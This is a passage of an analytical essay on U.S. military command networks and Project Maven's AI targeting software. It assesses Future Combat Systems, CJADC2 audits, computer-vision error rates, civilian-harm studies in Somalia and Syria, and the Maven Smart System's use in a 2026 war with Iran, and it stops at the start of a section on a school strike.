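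Software was to control 95 per cent of the functions of the Army's Future Combat System, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008). By then the Army expected to need 95.1 million lines of code, almost three times its 2003 estimate and about four times as many as in the next largest military programme. The teams writing five major parts of the software told GAO that their instructions had arrived late, poorly defined or incomplete. An Army spokesman, quoted in Nextgov's *GAO: Software design could hinder Future Combat System* (2008), replied that the programme was nowhere close to failure and called it "a commitment, not an option".

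The schedule was perhaps the worst mistake. The Army planned its first major test of the network for fiscal year 2012, after engineers had settled the vehicles' design and about a year before production. It would therefore have decided how much armour to leave off before finding out whether information could replace it. By the 2013 production decision, the Army would have asked Congress for more than $50 billion.

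### The cancellation

In March 2009, GAO suggested that Congress hold back some of the programme's money until the Army could show a complete budget and more mature technology. In April, Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, announced that he was cancelling the vehicles. He said that a design relying on information to make up for thin armour did not reflect what the military had learned in Iraq and Afghanistan. Detecting the enemy first does little to protect a crew from a bomb buried the night before. The Army ended the programme that year and moved some of its other equipment into new programmes.

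The Army committed itself to replacing armour with information long before it could test the idea. Nobody tried the full concept in the field, so its cancellation does not prove that information can never replace armour.

RAND judged the Army's intent "largely correct" and mostly blamed the execution. It praised the decision to plan for the brigade as a whole, but each branch of the Army wrote detailed requirements for its own equipment, which left engineers little freedom to accept a worse vehicle for the sake of a better brigade. The Army also halved the time for writing requirements, and its leaders promised so much in public that they found it hard to back down. RAND's verdict seems generous, because better management could not have supplied the real-time intelligence the vehicles needed.

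The Pentagon still often starts programmes before the technology is ready. Of the 40 programmes that entered one of its fast-track processes between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

### Joint all-domain command and control

In 2019 the Pentagon set out to connect the equipment of all its services on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, an effort it called joint all-domain command and control (JADC2). Unlike Future Combat Systems, which was one service's plan to build new equipment, JADC2 had to link hundreds of systems that different services already owned and guide what they bought next. In 2023 the Pentagon added "combined" to the name to show that the effort included allies (Demarest, 2023, *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*).

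The effort addressed a real problem. In many operations centres, analysts read information from several screens and type it into another system, which the military calls "swivel chair" analysis. This is slow and makes mistakes more likely.

The early slogan, "every sensor to every shooter", described a much larger goal than ending retyping. A senior Air Force official later told GAO that people in the military had largely come to consider it unrealistic and unhelpful. Most shooters have no use for most sensors' data, and sending it to them would use up their radio bandwidth.

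In briefings from 2020 to 2024, the Pentagon described the effort as a way of fighting and said it had no fixed cost or schedule and no single end state. That flexibility made some sense because the technology was changing quickly, but it also meant nobody could tell whether the effort had succeeded. In February 2024 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon had achieved a "minimum viable" version (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). Little more than a year later, GAO found that the Pentagon had no way to track its progress.

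### The April 2025 audit

GAO auditors interviewed officials from the military services and all 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport, for *Defense Command and Control* (2025). They found no framework to guide spending across the Pentagon or to measure what it achieved. An October 2024 document listed 12 things the connected systems should be able to do, such as tracking targets continuously and sharing data with allies, but officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the joint effort.

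GAO listed large data-sharing projects at eight of the commands, in addition to separate programmes in the Army, Navy and Air Force. It warned that people were probably solving problems that others had already solved, though it did not estimate how much money this wasted. Some differences between these projects may be worth paying for, since ships scattered across an ocean need different communications from an army headquarters. Separate networks are also harder for an enemy to disable all at once.

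The Pentagon was running experiments about every three months to connect existing systems, and some went well. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said methods from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. The published audit does not report how many of those targets were correct or what striking them achieved. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and thought AI might raise this to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock.

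The results of a less dramatic experiment are easier to believe. Planners had been collecting information about operations and supplies separately, then combining it in slide decks. After engineers connected the operations and supply systems, planners could see immediately whether a plan would run short of supplies, and change it.

Successes like these did not spread easily. The experimenters often recorded what they had learned, but the Pentagon had no good way to share it. Officers at XVIII Airborne Corps said their methods were hard for others to copy because there were no written guidelines.

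GAO was auditing management, so it naturally found mostly management problems. It did not test whether the connected systems would survive jamming, so its findings do not show that bureaucracy is the only obstacle. The Pentagon fully accepted two of GAO's three recommendations. It partly accepted the third, which called for a framework, arguing that its existing process for managing investments would serve that purpose once it matured. GAO still lists all three as open.

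### The decisions of 2026

The Pentagon responded to the fragmentation by centralizing. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a plan to speed up the joint effort, with the Maven Smart System at its centre, and asked whether the effort needed a single manager (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, 2026). The budget request for fiscal year 2027 included more than $2 billion to put command-and-control software on "a single pane of glass" (DefenseScoop, *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond 'fragmented'*, 2026). More than $1.5 billion of that was to give more people access to Maven. The combatant commands must also move their everyday computing onto one common network by the end of fiscal 2028 (Harper, *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands*,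 2026).

The Army is building another battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control, and seems to have learned from Future Combat Systems. It buys many of the radios and computers commercially, gives them to soldiers early and changes the design after each test. It has also tried competing software from Anduril and Lockheed Martin in different divisions. Because the units receiving the network keep their existing armour, a failure would be much less dangerous to crews than it would have been under Future Combat Systems.

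The Army is less clear about what the network will cost. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), published in August, found that the Army had requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026 but had no estimate of the total. The Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032 but had no detailed schedule of which units would get the network each year. Equipping the first division cost over $1 billion. The price will vary with the type of division, but at that rate 11 divisions would cost more than $11 billion, not counting the corps or the cost of running the network.

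The Army began extending the network anyway, after a large exercise in the Mojave Desert that summer. In September III Armored Corps became the first unit to replace an older network with it under the Army's new fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October Anduril won a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to supply it to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

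### What better software can fix

Some of the obstacles to a common network are technical and others are institutional. Software helps with both kinds, but not equally.

| Obstacle | Kind | What better software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible data formats | Technical | Translate between them |
| Limited bandwidth | Technical | Send less data |
| Jamming | Technical | Switch to frequencies or routes that still work |
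| Interfaces that contractors own | Institutional | Little until the government obtains access |
| Classification | Institutional | Apply the rules faster, but not change them |
| Services' budget priorities | Institutional | Nothing |
| Missing agreements between allies | Institutional | Nothing |

Incompatible formats are the easiest problem to fix. If 100 systems each use their own format, connecting every pair takes 4,950 two-way translators. If they all translate to and from one common format, it takes 100. Programmers can write those translators, but first somebody has to choose the common format and persuade each service to pay for its share of the work. GAO found in earlier audits that the services tend to put their own projects ahead of joint ones.

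Software can reduce the demand for bandwidth. A 5-megabyte photograph takes over an hour to send on a slow radio link of 9,600 bits per second. If software near the sensor identifies a tank in the photograph and sends only its type, position and time, the message might be 100 bytes long and take less than a tenth of a second. This would have greatly helped the units in Iraq whose computers locked up while downloading intelligence. But the people who receive the message can't check the photograph to see whether the software was right.

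Software can't create more radio spectrum or overpower a strong jammer. The Army's fiscal 2026 budget request for the new network reflects this, with about 89 per cent going to radios, satellite links, computers and other infrastructure, and only 11 per cent to applications and data. An Army evaluation of a test early in 2026 found the communications resilient but noted that the test had not pushed them to their limits. The evaluation left for later any trials of how the data layer performs when connections are disrupted.

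Classification causes some of the longest delays. Officials told GAO that the services can decide how to classify their data but lack the authority to arrange the transfers between classification levels that a joint operation needs. A marking that bars foreigners from seeing a document can be hard to remove, even if sharing the document would help the United States. Software can reduce the need for separate networks by showing each user only what they have permission to see, but someone with authority still has to grant that permission. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a network that showed everything to everyone would give a single spy access to all of it.

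Including allies in the network requires agreements that the United States doesn't control. Australia and Japan may each share data with the United States, but if they have no agreement with each other, they can't join the same network. A coalition of the United States and ten allies contains 55 pairs of countries, and only ten of those pairs include the United States.

The Pentagon can avoid some of these negotiations at home by buying one product for everyone, as it is now doing with Maven. This should reduce the translation work and make it harder for the services to diverge. But it also gives one supplier much power over price and over what others may connect. Officials at several organizations raised that concern with GAO in 2025. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would be locked in for a decade if Palantir, Maven's maker, turned it into the platform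 on which all the others depend.

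## What did Project Maven achieve in its first years, 2017 to 2022?

The platform that the Pentagon now wants at the centre of its joint network grew out of a small project to help analysts watch drone video. By 2017, a single American drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and a team working around the clock could study only a fraction of it (Allen, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2017). Analysts spent much of their time counting cars or people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist and author of the history *Project Maven* (2026), gives the example of five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, 2026).

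The video was useful because, after a roadside bomb exploded, analysts could rewind the recording to see who had planted the bomb and where they had gone. But there was more video than the analysts could watch. *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (Trajectory Magazine, 2017) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the project's director, thought it unrealistic to add another 1,000 analysts. Unlike at Anaconda, where the sensors never detected many of the enemy's positions, the sensors here had often recorded the enemy in video that nobody watched.

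Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 in a two-page memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). He told the team to "augment or automate" the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State, starting with software that would detect objects, classify them and alert analysts. The aim was to lighten the analysts' workload and produce more useful intelligence. Work wanted the team to add software to existing systems in 90-day rounds, but his memo set no date for using the software in combat and no standard of accuracy.

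Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project day to day, said in July 2017 that the software would be in the field by the end of the year and would initially look for 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". But *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book, reports that Cukor and his backers had intended from the outset to use AI for targeting.

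### How the software learned to find things

Computer vision of this kind learns from examples. To teach software to find trucks, people first draw boxes around the trucks in thousands of images and label them. A neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, then guesses where the trucks are. A training procedure compares each guess with the human labels and adjusts the values to make the next guess slightly better. After enough repetitions, the network can usually find trucks in new images. It gives each guess a score, and the software draws a box on the video wherever the score is above a threshold the engineers chose.

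Maven's first training sets required more than 150,000 hand-labelled images, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. Another program, Minotaur, calculated the coordinates of each boxed object and placed it on a map. Analysts had previously done this by hand, as Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) explains.

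The software can miss a truck, or it can raise a false alarm by drawing a box around something else, such as a rock. Engineers can lower the threshold to catch more trucks, but this usually causes more false alarms. Raising it usually has the opposite effect.

Both kinds of mistake become more common when the video differs from the training images. A network learns whatever separates people from their surroundings in the examples, so it can fail in new surroundings. Shanahan said that the first place Maven deployed had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, says that early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared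 against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder Maven. A different camera or altitude can also change how a truck looks. The usual remedy is to label images from the new place and retrain the network, which takes time and can't start until somebody has filmed the place.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

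Most of a good detector's alarms can be false when its target is rare, as with insurgents hidden in a city. In an example with invented numbers, a drone films open country at night, and the software checks 100,000 patches of ground, 200 of which contain a person. It draws a box on 90 per cent of the patches that contain a person and on 1 per cent of the empty ones. That makes 180 correct boxes and 998 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the boxes contain a person.

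The table shows how that share changes with the place and the threshold. In the last row, the terrain differs from the training images, so the software detects 60 per cent of the people and wrongly marks 3 per cent of the empty patches.

| Invented case | People detected | People missed | False alarms | Boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 180 | 20 | 998 | 15% |
| Open country, higher threshold | 120 | 80 | 100 | 55% |
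| Town with 10,000 people | 9,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 91% |
| Unfamiliar open country | 120 | 80 | 2,994 | 4% |

The detector in the town is the same as the one in the first row, and its boxes are right much more often only because there are more people to find. A single accuracy figure therefore means little without an explanation of what was counted and where. "Sixty per cent accurate" might mean that the software found 60 per cent of the people or that 60 per cent of its boxes contained a person. The published figures for Maven generally come with no indication of which is meant.

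A detector that is wrong 85 per cent of the time can still be useful. If an analyst takes five seconds to check each box, the 1,178 boxes in the first row take about an hour and 40 minutes, far less than watching a whole night of video. But the analyst saves that time only by skipping the rest of the video, and so never sees the 20 people the software missed. Cukor's hope of doubling or tripling each analyst's output depended on the software missing so little that analysts could skip the rest.

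### The first users switched it off

The team met its deadline. In early December 2017, about eight months after Work's memo, analysts began using Maven's software on live video from ScanEagle, a small drone. Government Executive reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60 per cent of the time at first, and about 80 per cent after just over a week and six rounds of updates. Allen wrote that month that users were giving the technology "strong praise" and called the project's success "frankly incredible".

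Manson's account of Somalia, where the software also arrived that December, is very different. The team chose the country partly because one member knew a commander there and partly because a failure would attract less attention. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so the boxes around objects flickered on and off as it found them in one frame and lost them in the next. It also picked up everything. Analysts found this distracting and quickly stopped using the software, Manson says in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes her book as saying that the software "may as well have been in a closet".

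The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the software. One choice was whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the shoulder. During a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed. The detection impressed even doubters on the team, but more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. Manson says the technology remained "extremely shonky" for years.

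Both accounts may be accurate, since they describe different places. Government Executive reported on a trial at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, where engineers had spent the week adapting the software to that location. Manson's account is the better evidence of how the first users in Somalia reacted. She interviewed hundreds of people over several years, whereas Government Executive's figures came from the project and Allen wrote within weeks of the first deployment. Kraus reasonably wonders whether some of Manson's sources gave her a curated view, but people trying to flatter the project are unlikely to have told her that users unplugged it.

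Cukor put barely tested software into live wars. He argued that only real use would improve it and teach troops when to trust it. This was a better way to find problems than the Army's plan for Future Combat Systems, which would have settled the vehicles' design before testing the network. An analyst could also turn Maven off and go back to watching the screen, so an early failure did little harm.

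The project expanded quickly despite its problems. In 2018 Maven's software reached more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan. Google had supplied some of the algorithms. After employees protested, it decided that year not to renew its contract, but other companies took over the work. Allen had put the project's initial cost at about $70 million. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) requested $221 million for fiscal 2020, partly to extend Maven to captured documents, underwater sound and other kinds of data.

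Maven showed signs of progress. As American forces were about to launch a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, the software detected the shepherd in less than a second. This example shows how computer vision could save civilians, but it is only one replayed clip, and the published story does not include the number of false detections the software made on it.

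In 2022, the war in Ukraine again tested the software in unfamiliar conditions. At first it performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Engineers collected new satellite images, retrained the models overnight and cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen. American officers soon used Maven to help find possible targets for the Ukrainians, and on the busiest day they passed on 267. But long after it arrived in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, it would produce 1,000 false alarms across an area of about ten kilometres by ten, the size of the area that commanders searched before Anaconda.

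Outsiders have little other evidence for judging the early software. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (January 2022) examined four contracts and one cooperative agreement. It concluded that officials had monitored them properly and followed the rules, but that the Maven team had not written down its methods and could lose that knowledge when people left. The team supplied the missing documents before publication. The evaluation covered contract management and did not assess whether the software found the right objects or helped analysts do twice as much work.

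### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Supporters also expected Maven to protect civilians. After an American drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one team member wrote that the victims would have lived if the military had started using AI to analyze its drone video sooner. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), a study published in November by Airwars and the news site The Intercept, casts doubt on such claims.

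The study uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the results. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from these results.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
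| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the higher toll per strike. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be chance. About nine strikes harmed civilians before and a little over 30 did after, and a difference in shares that large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

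The United States also changed its rules for strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Either change could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike without any new software.

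The pace of bombing has continued to vary with presidential policy. *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command counted 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019, a record at the time, and 124 in 2025, when Trump was back in office. Maven had been in use for years by 2025, so its arrival cannot explain that year's surge.

Maven could still have contributed to the rise in strikes. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and Shabibi points out that a rise in strikes is consistent with that. But analysts in Somalia disconnected the software soon after it arrived, so it can't have found many targets during that time. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026, the version on Airwars' site) explains that the number of strikes Maven assisted is classified, so nobody outside the government knows how often the analysts used it later. Shabibi accepts that this makes it almost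 impossible to establish AI's part in the deaths.

The study therefore can't show that Maven caused civilian deaths. It also can't rule out that Maven prevented some, since looser rules could have hidden the benefit. But civilian harm did not visibly fall when Maven arrived, so supporters can't cite Somalia as evidence that the software saved lives. To separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with other strikes from the same period and under the same rules.

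### The van at Barisha

A strike in Syria on the night of 26 October 2019 shows more clearly how a detection can lead to a death. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha, and most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a van that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men in the van died, and the survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right arm.

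Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Days later, the general in command said the van had "displayed hostile intent", according to NPR's investigation, as quoted by the public radio station WFDD. According to a Pentagon file described by Michigan Public (2023), the van turned onto the road towards the compound at 11:26 p.m., with American troops about 344 metres ahead. The troops had earlier fired near the village to warn civilians to stay indoors, but Barakat said he and his friends saw no warning.

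The military said the van then accelerated towards a helicopter, which fired on it and fired again at the men as they ran. Michigan Public (2020) reports that the military classified the men as enemy combatants, although they had not opened fire and it found no evidence that they were armed. A later 14-page review again concluded that the raid had harmed no civilians, according to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, whose author works for Airwars.

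If Manson's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. But it mattered who was inside, and even a perfect vehicle detector would not have shown that. A human was in the loop, but the troops had little time to find out more, because a van travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 344 metres in about 31 seconds.

It is harder to say whether the men would have lived without Maven. According to the Pentagon's file, troops saw the van themselves as it approached, so they might have fired on it anyway, perhaps at closer range and in greater alarm. An earlier alert can give soldiers more time to identify a vehicle, or let them attack it sooner. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

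## Has the Maven Smart System kept the promise since 2023?

Project Maven's early software could draw a box around a truck, but people still had to move that finding through several other systems before anyone could act on it. The Maven Smart System, which runs on software from Palantir, handles most of those later steps. It has made American targeting much faster since 2023, but there is little public evidence that it has made targeting more accurate. The largest war in which the United States has used it was still going on after nine months.

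### One map instead of eight systems

Maven puts data on one map, including drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed 179 sources of data into it in 2024, according to figures from Manson's book that CSIS cites. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work Maven does used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems by September 2026.

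Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the original project, said that analysts had been spending about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. By this rough estimate, each analyst could do about 33 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 33) if a platform did all the collecting and the analysis took as long as before. That gain would not require software that can recognize a tank. A good part of what officials credit to AI may therefore come from connecting databases, which the Pentagon had struggled for years to do with its joint network.

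The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did the most to shape the platform. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Cukor steered money and effort away from intelligence analysis and towards helping the corps's artillery find and hit targets. In 2020 the corps began the Scarlet Dragon exercises. One of its generals, John Cogbill, told a conference that their first aim was to run AI on images of large areas and pass likely targets digitally to a unit that could fire (MeriTalk, 2024).

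Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, and the programme sometimes gave several companies the same task to see whose product worked best. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress more by how efficiently his soldiers could hit targets than by planned milestones. The Army had taken nearly the opposite approach with Future Combat Systems.

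### One target, from detection to strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile missile launcher parked beside a warehouse. The table shows what would happen next in Maven, based on the Pentagon's public demonstrations and Probasco's account of the exercises.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Scans the image and draws a yellow box around the launcher | Nothing yet |
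| Identify | Shows other reports from the same place | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Select | Records the target and its status | Staff decide whether it is lawful to attack and how urgent it is |
| Match | Ranks the aircraft and missiles within reach | An officer picks one |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
| Strike | Sends the order | A crew fires |
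| Assess | Shows new images and stores the findings | Analysts judge what the strike destroyed |

People act at six of the seven steps, so a human is in the loop, but each person relies on the work done before them. By the time the request reaches the commander, the launcher is a confirmed target with coordinates and a recommended weapon. If the analyst misread the image, everyone afterwards can do their job properly and still destroy the wrong thing.

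Armies also keep lists of fixed sites, such as bases and headquarters, that analysts identified months or years earlier. Nobody has to find or identify these targets again before a strike, and the map may only show what is already recorded in the database.

Speed puts more pressure on the human steps. Army leaders told Probasco's team that they hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour with Maven, counting decisions not to strike. A cell of 20 people has 20 person-hours of attention available each hour, or 72 seconds per decision, shared among everyone who has to look at the target. At that pace, human control could easily become nominal: a person formally approves an action but lacks the time, information or ability to reject it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September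 2026 raised a similar concern.

### What language models added

Palantir later added large language models, which can answer questions and summarize documents. An analyst can ask Maven about the battlefield in ordinary English or have it look for patterns across thousands of detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told Manson that the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest what to do. Another tool searches the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which could shorten one of the delays that have held back the joint network. Anthropic's Claude was the first of these models on Maven. After a dispute over how the military could use it, the Pentagon planned to move its classified work to other companies' models by October 2026.

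An anonymous intelligence official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together that would be a fiftyfold gain, though the claim comes with no baseline. Even if it is right, it can't apply to the steps that people perform. Suppose a target used to take nine hours to find and identify, and people then took an hour to decide what to do. Making the first nine hours fifty times as fast would cut them to about 11 minutes, but the whole process would be only about eight times as fast. Almost all the remaining time would be human deliberation, so going much faster would require shortening it.

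Language models also make mistakes that are harder to check. An analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the image underneath, but has to read all 300 reports to check a summary of them.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from Probasco's study of the XVIII Airborne Corps, which found that about 20 people using Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many still consider that cell the most efficient in American history.

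In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers practised the whole process of finding, choosing and attacking targets. They began with simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise.

Her study was about how the military managed to build the software, so it covers the comparison only briefly. She does not say whether the corps matched the 2003 cell in number of targets, speed or accuracy. The two staff numbers may also have been counted differently. The 20 were members of the cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members", which could include people who supported it from elsewhere. The earlier cell was also working in a real war, against people who were trying not to be found, whereas on a practice range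 somebody knows where all the targets are.

The 20 also had a lot of help. At least 21 companies worked on the platform, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. Palantir engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. But this help probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because even if 70 companies had each assigned ten people, the total including the 20 would have been 720, a little over a third of the 2003 figure. Maven has probably reduced the number of people needed to process each target, but it is unclear by how much.

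Maven has not obviously reduced the number of people involved across the armed forces. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and about 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had passed 100,000, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened access again on 1 October.

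These users are clearly having a better experience than the analysts in Somalia who disconnected the first version, though not all of them had a choice. The March 2026 order called for Maven to become a programme of record by the end of September. The Marine Corps has told its units to file situation reports through an app housed in Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System*, a collection of its coverage. An account holder may use Maven every hour to choose targets or once a week to file a report. Still, the number of users doubled during a war, when people had good reason to avoid tools that didn't work.

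### How accurate is it?

The most useful public figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times. In those data, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and it fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

Software that is less accurate than a person can find far more targets. Suppose 100 tanks are spread across 10,000 images, and an analyst has time to study 1,000 of the images. If the accuracy figures mean the share of tanks found, the analyst will look at images containing ten tanks and find about eight. Maven can scan all 10,000 images and flag 60 tanks. If the analyst then recognizes 84 per cent of those, the two together find about 50, which is six times as many as the analyst alone but only half of the total. In bad weather they would find about 25.

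This assumes that false alarms don't take up the analyst's time. It also assumes that the analyst judges each box independently of its label, although a person who sees a box labelled "tank" may be more inclined to see a tank. The published figures leave out both effects.

Maven is probably more accurate now than it was in 2024. Computer vision has improved quickly, and Maven's engineers showed in Ukraine that they could retrain their models overnight. CSIS reports that by all accounts the platform has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, and that it speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But CSIS gives no accuracy figures, and neither did the officials Harper quoted in September 2026, who talked about the number of targets and users.

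Camouflage may be harder to overcome than bad weather. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was talking about drones rather than Maven, but computer vision on any platform has to find camouflaged targets.

Soldiers in the exercises noticed when the weather made Maven's algorithms worse, and the developers adjusted them. The soldiers also switched algorithms off when accuracy fell, which Probasco reasonably regards as justified scepticism. It is encouraging that users could tell when the software was failing. This would be harder in a war, where nobody can check the answers against a list of practice targets.

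The programme hired MORSE Corporation to test the software continuously. That was sensible, but a tester working for the programme is not fully independent, and Probasco reports none of its scores. The reviews by the Pentagon's inspector general and GAO covered contracts and management. None of this was an outside test of whether Maven identifies the right targets when an enemy is hiding or jamming its data links. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven made strikes more accurate or less harmful to civilians. That fairly describes the public evidence, though the Pentagon may have better results that it keeps secret.

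### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, the American military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, about one every 86 seconds. The attacks that day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. In a March statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the military praised AI tools for turning work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Stanley said Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and called the results "magic on the battlefield".

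The equipment worked on a very large scale in a real war, which SAGE never did. It also seems to have made the military better at its task, if that task is to strike many targets quickly. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it got that number.

It is hard to tell how much Maven contributed. The military had been able to prepare targets before the war, so it did not have to find all of them on the first day. The pace then fell to about 324 targets a day over the next 37 days. If Maven can process targets as fast as officials say, something else must have limited the pace, such as a shortage of aircraft, missiles or targets worth hitting.

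Throughput also does not measure mistakes. If a hypothetical 1 per cent of the targets were wrong, American forces would have struck about ten wrong targets on the first day and 130 in 38 days. At a tenth of the pace, the same error rate would have produced a tenth as many. A faster system must therefore be more accurate than the one it replaces to keep the number of mistakes from rising.

The campaign's results were much less impressive. In late November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and that few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". More speed was of little use by then, because the military had struck most of the targets it knew about and Iran had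 not given in.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The Air Force had made a similar mistake in Laos, where it counted thousands of trucks destroyed while supplies kept moving south. The defence of Maven is that software doesn't choose a country's war aims. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended, and an unwise war would have gone badly with slower targeting too.

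That defence is valid, but the Pentagon promised more than a faster way to process targets. It justified making Maven permanent by citing a "decision advantage", and the war does not show that American leaders made better decisions. Stanley acknowledged that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last. He now wants to use data to plan supplies for fights of 90 to 180 days, which may be more useful than finding the next thousand targets.

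### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, an attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Estimates of the dead range from 156 to more than 180, most of them children.

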